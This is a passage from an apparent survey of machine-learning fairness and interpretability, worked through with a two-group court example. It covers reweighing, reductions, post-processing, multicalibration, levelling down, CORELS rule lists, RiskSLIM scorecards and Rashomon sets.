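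If the criteria are evidence about fairness, training a model to satisfy them does not necessarily make it fairer. Wrongly detaining more white defendants could equalise false positive rates without helping any Black defendant, and Fleisher calls this kind of change "news management". He thinks enforcing the criterion can repair some violations, such as a miscalibration caused by biased training data, but the designers have to know the cause first. The weakness of his account is that it offers little to a regulator who needs a rule, because it covers when to investigate but not what would count as a fair result.

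### Judging the institution instead

Other critics think all these arguments focus on the wrong thing. Ben Green and Lily Hu wrote in 2018 that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Green contrasts "formal" fairness, which examines a decision procedure in isolation, with "substantive" fairness, which also considers the social hierarchies behind the data and what the decision does to people. If base rates differ because of past oppression, and a high score leads to jail, every available algorithm will add to the harm. Reformers can reduce the inequality that produces the difference, or lower the stakes of the decision. If a high score brought a defendant help with housing or treatment, the theorems would still hold, but an unequal false positive rate would no longer mean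 more wrongful detention.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed might still be unjust. He argues that the question of whether an algorithm is fair is either about its statistics, which have little to do with what happens to people, or about the whole system of decision making, which nobody can judge from the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties eased bail more in response to the scores than judges in racially mixed cities did. The scores were not more biased than the judges had been.

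Narayanan uses hiring software to show how attention to bias can displace other questions. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that digitally adding a bookshelf to a candidate's background greatly raised the candidate's score on one video-interview tool. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs, so poorer people bear most of the indignity, and a criterion applied to a single system cannot measure that. Narayanan calls fairness research in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because the software itself covers up a hiring process that doesn't work.

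Narayanan also doubts that people can state their values before they see the policies. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover how much they value speed over accuracy, for example, only by choosing between particular policies. If so, a designer who asks officials for an objective at the start will get an arbitrary answer, or will have to choose the objective without them. Narayanan wants goals to be set while models are being built and tested, in a way the public can follow. He still sees a use for numbers, and praises a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied such a high threshold for detention that no existing risk tool could identify anyone who met it.

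### What the parties disagree about

A defender of formal criteria can accept most of this. An institution that uses a score still has to choose a training target and a threshold, and those choices affect groups differently whether or not anyone measures the effect. Narayanan's own evidence from Kentucky is a comparison between racial groups, and he accepts fairness metrics as diagnostics, though never as constraints. Hedden adds that a society can offset the effects of one policy by changing another. If a congestion charge burdens poor drivers heavily, the government can keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, it might keep an accurate risk score and change the bail law.

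The dispute is partly about whether predictions themselves can be unfair. Hedden and Lazar think they can, while Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) hold that only the use of a prediction can be. Beigang, in *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness*, treats biased predictions and unjust allocations as separate problems that need different solutions. These positions often lead to the same practical advice. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. Long rejects them as a measure of unfairness but thinks abolishing most pretrial detention is plausibly the fairest course.

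The deeper disagreement is about what a person can demand. Hedden and Long think she can demand that others judge her accurately on the available evidence, by the same standard as everyone else. Grant, Lazar and Stone think she can also object to the state of the evidence, if injustice has made people like her harder to judge correctly. The difference matters most when the algorithm is the only thing it is politically possible to change. Hedden accepts that there may then be good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that harms a disadvantaged group, even if its predictions are fair. He would call this preventing harm or reducing injustice, while his opponents would say it makes the algorithm fairer.

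## Algorithms that enforce a fairness criterion

Once a court or a lender has chosen a fairness criterion, its engineers can impose it by altering the records before training, changing what the training procedure optimises, or adjusting the output of the finished model. An organisation that buys its model from a vendor can often only adjust the output.

The two-group court example can illustrate all three. Groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each, and 50% of A and 20% of B reoffend. The classifier catches 80% of reoffenders in both groups, but it wrongly flags 20% of the defendants who don't reoffend in A and only 5% in B. It makes a total of 280 errors.

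### Changing the training data

Reweighing starts from records that include each person's group and outcome, and gives every record a weight. Holistic AI, whose software library includes the method, defines the weight as an expected probability divided by an observed one:

W(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g and Y = y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have group g and outcome y if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Half the defendants are in A and 35% of all defendants reoffended, so the numerator for reoffenders in A is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175. They make up 25% of the records, so each gets a weight of 0.175/0.25 = 0.7. The other members of A get 1.3, reoffenders in B get 1.75, and the other members of B get about 0.81. With these weights, both groups have a base rate of 35%. Engineers can then use any training procedure that accepts weights,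 and the resulting model does not need anyone's group as an input.

Reweighing is meant to achieve independence but cannot guarantee it, because the groups' features still differ. Suppose the court retrains its model on the weighted records with the original flag as the only feature. Among flagged people, reoffenders have a total weight of 560 and everyone else 162.5; among unflagged people, the totals are 140 and 1,137.5. The model with the lowest weighted error therefore reproduces the original flags, so it still flags 50% of A and 20% of B.

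Relabelling changes the recorded outcomes instead. Engineers train a model on the original data, find the records closest to its threshold, and switch their outcomes until the base rates match. In the court's data, they would record 150 reoffenders in A as not having reoffended, and 150 people in B who had not reoffended as having done so. This is hard to defend if the records are accurate, though it might correct records that are biased in a known direction.

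Engineers can also replace the features. For example, the court could convert each defendant's number of previous arrests into a rank within his group. Someone with more arrests than 90% of group A would then have the same value as someone with more arrests than 90% of group B, and the ranks would be distributed identically in both groups. With several features this is not enough, because a combination of ranks may still reveal the group. Researchers therefore train an encoder, a model that turns each record into new features. Hardt and colleagues describe a 2013 method by Richard Zemel and colleagues for finding features that are independent of the protected trait but keep as much of the other information as possible.

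Such a fair representation is appealing because the data holder can recode the data once and pass it on without having to trust the people who will train models on it. But when base rates differ, features that guarantee both independence and separation cannot carry any information about the outcome. A related technique, adversarial debiasing, is applied during training. A second model predicts each person's group from the predictor's output, and the predictor is penalized whenever that prediction is right.

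### A game between a learner and a price-setter

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, impose the criterion during training but leave the training procedure itself untouched. They treat the problem as a game between two players. A learner chooses a classifier, and a price-setter puts a price on each violation of the fairness constraints. The learner tries to make the following sum small, and the price-setter tries to make it large:

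error rate + Σ price × (violation − tolerance)

The game runs in rounds:

1. The learner trains the best classifier it can at the current prices. In the opening round the prices cancel out, so this is an ordinary classifier.
2. The price-setter measures how far the new classifier violates each constraint, and raises the prices of the violated constraints relative to the others.
3. The players repeat these steps until neither could gain more than a small amount by departing from its average play so far.

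The algorithm turns each fairness penalty into adjustments to the loss on individual records. If the classifier flags too many members of A, flagging any member of A adds to the loss, and flagging a member of B reduces it. The learner then minimises a weighted sum of errors, which existing software can do for decision trees, linear models and many other kinds of classifier.

Suppose the court wants independence, and the learner knows each defendant's group and calibrated score. The 500 people flagged in A and the 200 flagged in B score 0.8, unflagged members of A score 0.2, and unflagged members of B score 0.05. Each error has a loss of 1. Because the groups are the same size, adding a penalty of δ to each flag in A means subtracting δ from the loss for each flag in B. For a member of A who scores 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2 + δ if he is flagged and 0.8 if he is not. While δ is below 0.6,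 the learner keeps A's flags and A's flag rate stays at 50%, so the procedure that sets δ raises it. Once δ passes 0.6, the learner flags no one in A. B then has the higher flag rate, so δ falls again.

The penalty eventually stays near 0.6, while the learner alternates between the two classifiers. The game produces a randomised classifier that, for each defendant, uses the original classifier with probability 0.4 and the one with no flags in A with probability 0.6. On average, it flags 20% of each group. Missed reoffenders in A rise from 100 to 340, and total errors rise from 280 to 460.

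No fixed rule based on these scores could do this, because the only fixed rules with equal flag rates flag everyone or no one. The drawback of randomizing is that two defendants with identical records can get different flags. For users who want a fixed rule, Agarwal and colleagues suggest training a classifier at each of many penalty weights and picking the one that best balances accuracy and fairness. With two groups, this means searching over one weight for independence or two for equalized odds. With four groups, it means searching over three or six, which they consider too computationally demanding.

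The classifier in the court example uses group membership, but it doesn't have to, because the penalties apply only during training. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the trained classifier's error rate is close to the lowest possible for a fair classifier of the chosen kind. They also bound how far it can miss the fairness target on new people. For most kinds of classifier, this bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so it is about ten times larger for a group with 100 records than for one with 10,000.

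The method can enforce independence, equalized odds and any other criterion that compares averages across sets of people defined by fixed facts, such as their group and outcome. It cannot enforce calibration or equal positive predictive values, because those criteria compare people who received the same flag or score, and changing the classifier changes who those people are. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the game to outcomes with more than two categories and to several criteria at once, but the guarantees become vacuous if the criteria contradict one another.

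### Adjusting a finished classifier

The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues leaves the trained model alone and changes its flags. To set it up, the court needs a sample of people whose flags, groups and outcomes it knows. After that it needs only each new defendant's flag and group. The method chooses four probabilities: a₁ and a₀ are the chances that a flagged and an unflagged member of A end up with a flag, and b₁ and b₀ are the same for B. Under equalized odds, both groups must have the same TPR and FPR:

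TPR = 0.80a₁ + 0.20a₀ = 0.80b₁ + 0.20b₀

FPR = 0.20a₁ + 0.80a₀ = 0.05b₁ + 0.95b₀

There are 1,300 defendants who would not reoffend and 700 who would, so the number of errors to minimise is:

1,300 × FPR + 700 × (1 − TPR)

This is a linear programme, which software can solve exactly. The solution is a₁ = 1, a₀ = 0, b₁ = 0.96 and b₀ = 0.16. Everyone in A keeps the original result. In B, a flagged person keeps the flag with probability 0.96, and an unflagged person is flagged with probability 0.16. On average, this has the same effect as wrongly flagging another 120 members of B. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20. However, B's positive predictive value falls to 0.5, and total errors rise from 280 to 400.

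The linear programme leaves A's flags unchanged because it has no information that separates the correct ones from the wrong ones. It could lower A's false positive rate only by dropping flags at random, which would remove four correct flags for every wrong one. Making B's flags less accurate adds less to the loss. Hardt and colleagues show more generally that the group with the worst predictions determines how well an equalized-odds classifier can perform.

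If the model produces scores, the court can also set a different threshold for each group. If no pair of fixed thresholds makes both error rates equal across groups, it can choose at random between two thresholds for a group. Equal opportunity, which requires only one of these rates to be equal, normally needs just one fixed threshold per group.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that if a score is the best possible prediction from a person's features and group, adjusting it produces an equalized-odds classifier as accurate as any method can. If the score is close to the best possible, the adjusted classifier is close to the most accurate one. This supports training for accuracy first and dealing with fairness afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues object that post-processing may miss the most accurate fair classifier in practice, and that an organisation may not know people's groups when it makes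 decisions.

Post-processing also does not account for why the groups' error rates differ. Hardt and colleagues compare two imaginary scores. One combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language someone speaks at home. Adjusting this score for equalized odds removes the stand-in, which most people would call fair. The other score is a person's income, which directly determines whether she can repay a loan and is higher in one group. Adjusting it holds members of the richer group to a higher standard. Hardt and colleagues construct the two cases to have the same joint distribution of outcomes, groups and scores, so a method that uses only those three things must make the same correction in both.

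### Correcting one subgroup at a time

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues enforces multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated on every subgroup in a large collection. It can start from any existing score and repeats one operation:

1. Search the collection for a subgroup whose members with a given score have outcome 1 more or less often than that score implies, by more than the tolerance α.
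2. Shift those people's scores by the difference.
3. Search again, and stop when no such subgroup is left.

Suppose the court scores everyone in A at 0.5, although the 400 members with steady jobs reoffend only 25% of the time. The search finds this subgroup, and the algorithm lowers its members' scores to 0.25. The 600 members without steady jobs still score 0.5, but 67% of them reoffend, so the algorithm raises their scores to 0.67. It makes this correction even if "members of A without steady jobs" was never in the collection, because A is in the collection and the algorithm checks A's members separately at each score.

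The process has to stop because every correction reduces the total squared error. If m people's scores are off by d on average, shifting all of them by d reduces the sum of their squared errors by m × d². The first correction above reduces it by 400 × 0.25² = 25, and the second by about 17. The average squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0. If each correction covers at least a share q of the population and the average error is at least α, there can be at most 1/(qα²) corrections. With q at 5% and α at 0.05, that is 8,000. (The full version groups scores into narrow bands and ignores very small sets.)

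For the same reason, multicalibration does not reduce accuracy, as measured by squared error. Each step makes the scores more accurate on average for the people it affects, whereas the other methods usually add errors to close a gap.

The algorithm still needs enough data and computing time. It chooses each correction after looking at the results of earlier ones, so it could fit accidents of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use techniques from differential privacy to limit this. The running time of their general algorithm grows in proportion to the number of subgroups. Faster methods exist for some collections of subgroups, but the researchers prove that achieving multicalibration is about as hard as the well-known learning problem of finding a rule in the collection that predicts noisy data slightly better than chance.

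### Levelling down

When the court adjusted its flags for equalized odds, the number of people wrongly flagged in B rose from 40 to 160, and nobody in A benefited. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that many fairness methods similarly reach equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone. They call this levelling down, a term from a philosophical debate about whether equality is worth having when it benefits nobody. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Baumann derives the best decision rules under various fairness constraints and also finds cases where a constraint makes certain subgroups significantly worse off.

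Mittelstadt and his co-authors propose setting minimum standards that every group must meet, and improving results for the groups that fall short. The court might require a false positive rate of at most 15% in each group. B already meets this. With nothing but the existing flags, the court can comply by dropping a quarter of A's flags at random. The table compares the results:

| Rule | Wrongly flagged, A | Wrongly flagged, B | Missed reoffenders, A | Missed reoffenders, B | Total errors |
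|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flags | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 280 |
| Independence | 40 | 40 | 340 | 40 | 460 |
| Equalized odds | 100 | 160 | 100 | 40 | 400 |
| False positive rate of at most 15% | 75 | 40 | 200 | 40 | 355 |

The minimum standard spares 25 people in A from a wrongful flag and changes nothing for B. But the court misses another 100 reoffenders, which harms their future victims. Someone also has to choose the 15%, and a group can meet the standard and still be treated much worse than another.

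Better predictions for A would avoid most of these difficulties. If the court could collect records that lowered A's false positive rate to 5% while still catching 80% of reoffenders, equalized odds would hold without any adjustment, and total errors would fall to 205. Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives applies here because the court can avoid the 120 extra errors by improving its predictions for A. But the harm from those errors falls partly on members of B, 120 more of whom are wrongly flagged until the court improves its predictions, and it may never obtain the records to do so.

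### How the methods perform

Agarwal and colleagues tested their game against reweighing, relabelling and post-processing on data about incomes, reoffending, American bar exams and Dutch occupations. Reweighing often left a substantial gap between groups. Another method often beat relabelling on both accuracy and fairness. Post-processing reduced the gaps to levels statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than the game at a similar level of fairness. The game generally matched or beat the other methods. Although Agarwal and colleagues were testing their own method, the weaknesses they found in reweighing and post-processing are the ones to expect from the court example.

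Nearly all the methods reduced gaps with little loss of accuracy, whereas independence raised the court's error rate from 14% to 23%. The court's classifier had few distinct scores, so enforcing independence meant dropping flags that were right 80% of the time. Most real models give many different scores, so a method can start with people near the threshold. Dropping the flag of someone with a 52% risk adds only 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 expected errors. Small reductions in a gap therefore add few errors, and the expected errors added per person grow as the method moves further from the threshold.

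*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tests post-processing alone more broadly. Narla, an independent researcher, applied a tool from Fairlearn, a widely used software library, to models in eight evaluations, two of which used the same law school data. The evaluations covered areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The main measure was the gap in flag rates between the most and least flagged groups. Enforcing independence reduced this gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where it started above 20 percentage points, and widened it in three of the four where it started below 5 points.

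Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single person could determine the size of the gap. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the constraint reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. In the fifth failure, a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) predicted students' results. The tool had set its thresholds on the same records the forest had trained on and almost memorised. These thresholds widened the gap on new records from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla set the thresholds on records the forest had not seen, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

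Narla concludes that constraints can do harm where there was already little disparity, but the evidence for this is weak. The three gaps that widened went from 0.5 to 1.6 points, from 0.9 to 3.1 and from 1.8 to 1.9. All three stayed far below the 10 points that researchers often treat as acceptable, and two of them compared types of business, not groups of people.

The loss of accuracy varied widely. On the law school data, three models each reduced their gaps by 96 or 97%, but one lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy and another only 1.0. On the COMPAS data and a large income dataset, no model lost more than 3.5 points. These figures probably overstate how much accuracy was lost to fairness, because the tool also changed what the models were optimising. It chose thresholds for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy among people with each outcome, however rare that outcome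 is.

The change of objective also makes the most striking result harder to interpret. One lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. The adjustment reduced this ratio to 0.97, close to parity, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from less than 4% overall to about 40% in every quarter, although only 20% defaulted. This looks like levelling down, since borrowers at all income levels became more likely to be turned down. However, Narla did not test the new objective without the fairness constraint, so it is unclear how much of the increase the constraint caused.

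Friedler and colleagues reported in 2019 that the performance of fairness methods also varied with how researchers happened to split the data into training and test sets. Elzayn and Goldin found that methods tend to close one kind of gap and widen another, which a benchmark that reports a single criterion will miss.

### When the test data are biased too

All these evaluations treat the recorded outcomes as correct. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when those outcomes are wrong. It uses an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Skills and experience were comparable across age groups, so any difference in callbacks could be attributed to age. Employers called back 19% of younger applicants and 14% of middle-aged and older ones.

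Sariola and colleagues trained classifiers to imitate the employers, as a company might when it automates its hiring. They tried a common correction, which deletes from the training data randomly chosen older applicants who got no callback, until both groups have the same callback rate. Applied to the whole dataset, this would remove about 6,300 people. To judge the result, they compared false positive rates, meaning the share of applicants recorded as getting no callback whom the classifier would call back.

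Biased records distort this measure. If an employer rejected a good older applicant because of her age, and the classifier recommends her, her recommendation counts as a false positive. A classifier that treats older applicants fairly therefore appears to favor them. To correct for this, Sariola and colleagues used a model to estimate how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback. They then switched the outcomes that age seemed most likely to have decided, until both groups had equal callback rates. They could stop there because the groups in this experiment did not differ in their qualifications. In ordinary hiring data the groups might differ, so nobody would know when to stop.

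For a random forest, the gaps in false positive rates were as follows. A positive number means that the classifier favoured younger applicants:

| Training data | Test data | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 |
| Resampled | Original | −3.1 |
| Resampled | Repaired | 4.2 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 |

Resampling seemed to remove and even reverse the bias against older applicants when the classifiers were tested on the original data, but the bias was still there when they were tested on the repaired data. A neural network trained on resampled data had a gap of 9.5 points on the repaired test data. Deleting records equalised the callback rates but did not change the outcomes of the older applicants who remained, so the classifiers still learned from the employers' unfair rejections.

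The problem grew when Sariola and colleagues made the data more like ordinary hiring records, in which age and qualifications are often related. Employers valued Spanish, so they removed applicants until 90% of the younger group spoke it, compared with 10% of the older group. The neural network trained on resampled data then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original test data, but favoured younger ones by 27 points on the repaired data.

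The repaired outcomes are estimates, and nobody knows how good these fictitious applicants would have been at the job. The same procedure repaired both the training and test data, which gives the classifier trained on repaired data an advantage in the comparison. The study also covers only one experiment, on age. Its finding about resampling is better supported than the proposed repair, because that finding depends only on the employers' bias against older applicants, which the design of the original experiment established.

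Biased records also affect estimates of how much enforcing fairness reduces accuracy. A classifier that stops imitating unfair rejections will look less accurate when the test data count those rejections as correct. Sariola and colleagues cite Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), who argued from simulations that the conflict between accuracy and fairness can shrink or disappear once researchers account for such biases. Accuracy losses like those measured in Narla's evaluation may therefore result partly from biased records. An organisation can check this only if it has evidence about outcomes that does not come from its own past decisions.

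## Models built to be understood

Engineers can add a penalty for complexity to the training objective, just as they can add one for unfairness. Training then favours an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person can work through every step by hand. That depends mostly on the model's size, so researchers usually use size as a proxy for how hard a model is to understand.

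The measure of size depends on the kind of model. A decision tree's size is its number of leaves, the endpoints where it gives a prediction. A rule list, a series of if-then statements applied in order, is measured by its number of rules. A scoring system, which adds up small whole-number points, is measured by the number of features that carry points. To support limits on size, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites research that people can handle only about seven items at once. But she says no single measure suits every field, and in some it may matter more that a risk score never falls as the number of past convictions rises.

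### A price for each leaf

The usual objective for a decision tree is:

error rate + λ × number of leaves

Suppose a tree with four leaves has a 32% error rate and a tree with eight leaves has a 30% error rate. The value of λ determines which one training selects:

| λ | Four leaves | Eight leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.360 | 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.380 |
| 0.004 | 0.32 + 0.016 = 0.336 | 0.30 + 0.032 = 0.332 |

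The smaller tree has the better score when λ is 0.01, and the larger tree does when λ is 0.004. The four extra leaves reduce error by two percentage points, or half a point each, so the larger tree scores better whenever λ is below 0.005. λ is therefore the extra error a designer will accept to have one leaf fewer. As with a fairness penalty, someone has to choose it, and they have little to base the choice on because nobody knows how much better a judge understands a tree with four leaves than one with five.

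### How an exact search avoids checking every model

Standard software builds decision trees greedily, choosing the most useful split at each step and never revisiting earlier choices. The resulting tree may be larger or less accurate than it needs to be, and Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that users can't tell by how much. Exact algorithms find a model and prove that no other model of the same kind has a lower objective value.

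Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced an exact algorithm for rule lists called CORELS. With λ at 0.005, it produced this list, or an equivalent one, in seven of ten training runs on ProPublica's data:

```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male, predict a new offence
else if age is 21–22 and there are 2–3 prior offences, predict a new offence
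else if there are more than 3 prior offences, predict a new offence
else predict no new offence
```

The algorithm had about 122 conditions to choose from. There are about 25 billion ways to arrange five of them in order, but CORELS can skip nearly all of them:

1. Start with an empty list, which makes the same prediction for everyone, and record its objective as the best so far.
2. Take a partial list and extend it with each unused condition in turn.
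3. For each extension, add up the errors among people its rules already cover and the penalty for its rules. Assume that everyone else will be classified correctly. This sum is a lower bound on the objective of any list that begins this way.
4. If the bound is no better than the best objective so far, discard the partial list and everything that could grow from it.
5. Otherwise, complete the list with a default prediction for everyone else. If its objective is the lowest yet, record it. Keep the partial list for further extension.
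6. Stop when no partial lists are left.

Suppose there are 1,000 defendants, λ is 0.01, and the best list so far has an objective of 0.36. A partial list of two rules covers 800 people and gets 345 of them wrong. Its bound is 0.345 + 0.02 = 0.365, so the list could not beat 0.36 even if later rules classified the other 200 people perfectly. With 122 conditions, this one comparison rules out 1,685,040 five-rule lists. If the bound had been 0.355, the two-rule list itself might still beat 0.36, but any longer version would add at least another 0.01 in penalties, so CORELS would not extend it.

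CORELS also uses other shortcuts to narrow the search. In this example, every rule in the best list must classify at least ten people correctly, because otherwise it would not be worth its penalty. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, CORELS needs to extend only the more accurate one. It can also account for unavoidable errors early. If 30 people have identical records and 12 of them reoffended, every possible model gets at least 12 of the 30 wrong, so CORELS can add those errors to the bound before the partial list classifies those people. The search on ProPublica's data took about a minute with this last shortcut, but without it the search ran out of memory after more than two hours on average.

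In one run, CORELS evaluated 28 million partial lists in 36 seconds. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to five rules would take nine hours, and every list of up to ten rules 21 million years. The proof of optimality covers only the training data, the listed conditions and the chosen λ, so accuracy on new records still needs testing.

Trees are harder to search than rule lists because both sides of every split can branch again. Lin and colleagues' algorithm, GOSDT, treats each side as a smaller problem, defined by the people who reach it. Different trees often group the same people together, so the algorithm can solve that problem once and reuse the answer. Newer methods give up some certainty to run faster. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a method that searches fully over the splits near the top of the tree and chooses greedily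 below, where a poor split does less harm. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, report a method that matched the best objective found by an exact solver on every dataset where both finished. On a dataset of news articles, it took under three minutes, while the exact solver took more than twenty hours.

### Scoring systems

Criminologists have used point scores since 1928, and doctors use hundreds of them. People traditionally chose the points by hand. An algorithm called RiskSLIM restricts each feature's points to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and chooses the points that minimise prediction loss plus a penalty of λ for each feature with nonzero points. Rounding the weights of an ordinary model is easier but often works badly. For example, three weights of 0.4 all round to zero, although together they can add 1.2 to a person's score.

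Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, used RiskSLIM to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be convicted on a new charge within two years. A defendant gets one point for each of the following:

- being 31 or younger at the time of the current charge
- having at least four prior misdemeanour charges
- having been charged with something in the last three years

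The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(2 − points)):

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

A lawyer can check this score without a calculator and see what would change it. Wang and colleagues add that a judge could adjust the total for something the records omit, such as by taking off three points for drug treatment. This is convenient, but the adjusted risk then rests partly on the judge's guess rather than on the data alone.

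### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should replace black boxes with interpretable models for decisions with serious consequences. She calls the widely assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests.

Her best-known evidence is the CORELS list. In ten rounds of testing on records of 6,907 people, such lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Eight other learning methods, including random forests, were not significantly better or worse. These accuracies are modest, since predicting "no new offence" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. The rule lists also had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS did. Because the lists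 were so simple, it was clear that age, sex and criminal history were enough to produce this disparity.

COMPAS is a slightly awkward example for Rudin. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret, and she says COMPAS is only secret. Its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published the model. The comparison with COMPAS is therefore an argument against buying secret tools, and only the comparison with random forests is relevant to complexity.

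Wang and colleagues ran a broader test of complexity on 1,956 records from Broward County, Florida, and about 250,000 from Kentucky. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. On two-year predictions, the best interpretable and best conventional models differed by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points in Florida and by 0.7 to 0.9 in Kentucky. These gaps are small, but most of the interpretable models that came closest were more complex than a three-line scorecard. One of the strongest in Kentucky used 28 thresholds on 14 features, and another could need a separate chart for every feature. In Kentucky, RiskSLIM's scorecards did worse than the other interpretable models, and on general reoffending over two years they came 0.3 points behind the Public Safety Assessment, a published tool the state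 already used. How much accuracy is lost by making a model transparent depends on how simple it has to be before people call it interpretable.

Rudin's other reasons don't require interpretable models to match the accuracy of black boxes exactly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who can't see how it works may not realise this. The company behind it also earns money from the secrecy without suffering the consequences when a defendant is wrongly jailed. Interpretable models also help people find faults in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

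She proposes that governments ban black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, because a regulator would not have to prove that a suitable simple model exists before acting. It would also measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that vendors often assume.

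### Where simple models fall short

Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in recognising images, where a rule about a single pixel would mean nothing. Her alternative is a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might identify a bird as a sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. Their reasoning is much easier to examine than an ordinary network's, but they fail Lipton's strictest test because nobody could work out by hand why two parts count as similar.

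People may not make better decisions with a model they can follow. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 people, described in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Only some could see how the model calculated its predictions. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Andrew Bell and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), found that in two public policy settings people could understand black-box models as well as supposedly interpretable ones.

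These studies weaken the claim that a readable model will make its users more alert. They do less to weaken the claim that it makes decisions easier to contest, because a defence lawyer with a week to examine one score can study it more closely than a participant pricing a series of apartments. A court that adopts a scorecard in the hope that judges will catch its errors should still test whether they do.

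### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. Training normally returns one model, but many others may perform almost as well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the existence of many good explanations of the same data. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical data and may not hold for a particular problem.

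In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) define the Rashomon set as every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times that of the best tree. On COMPAS data, with λ at 0.005 and ε at 0.15, this set contained about a trillion trees.

Models in the set can treat individuals very differently. Two classifiers disagree about a person only if exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can be as high as the sum of their error rates. If each is wrong about 25% of people, they could disagree about half of all people. Whether a defendant is flagged may then depend on which of several equally good models the software happened to return.

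To compute the set, Xin and colleagues first run GOSDT to find the best objective, then repeat the search with a looser rule for discarding candidates. In the earlier example, the best objective was 0.36, so the search discarded a partial list with a bound of 0.365. With ε at 0.02, the limit becomes 0.36 × 1.02 = 0.3672, so the search keeps that partial list. The algorithm saves memory by storing shared branches only once. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) changes the threshold in the same way for linear models with few features.

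The full search can still be very slow. PRAXIS, a 2026 method by Heile and colleagues, quickly builds a reasonably good tree on each side of a possible split and skips the split if the two trees together exceed the limit. It can miss members of the set, because a better pair of trees might have stayed within the limit. In tests where the full set was known, PRAXIS recovered at least 98% of the trees on average. On COMPAS data it took 0.09 seconds, compared with 65 seconds for Xin and colleagues' method. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) instead lists trees from best to worst, so a designer can stop after seeing enough.

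### Choosing a simple model that is also fairer

Suppose a search with λ at 0.01 finds these hypothetical trees:

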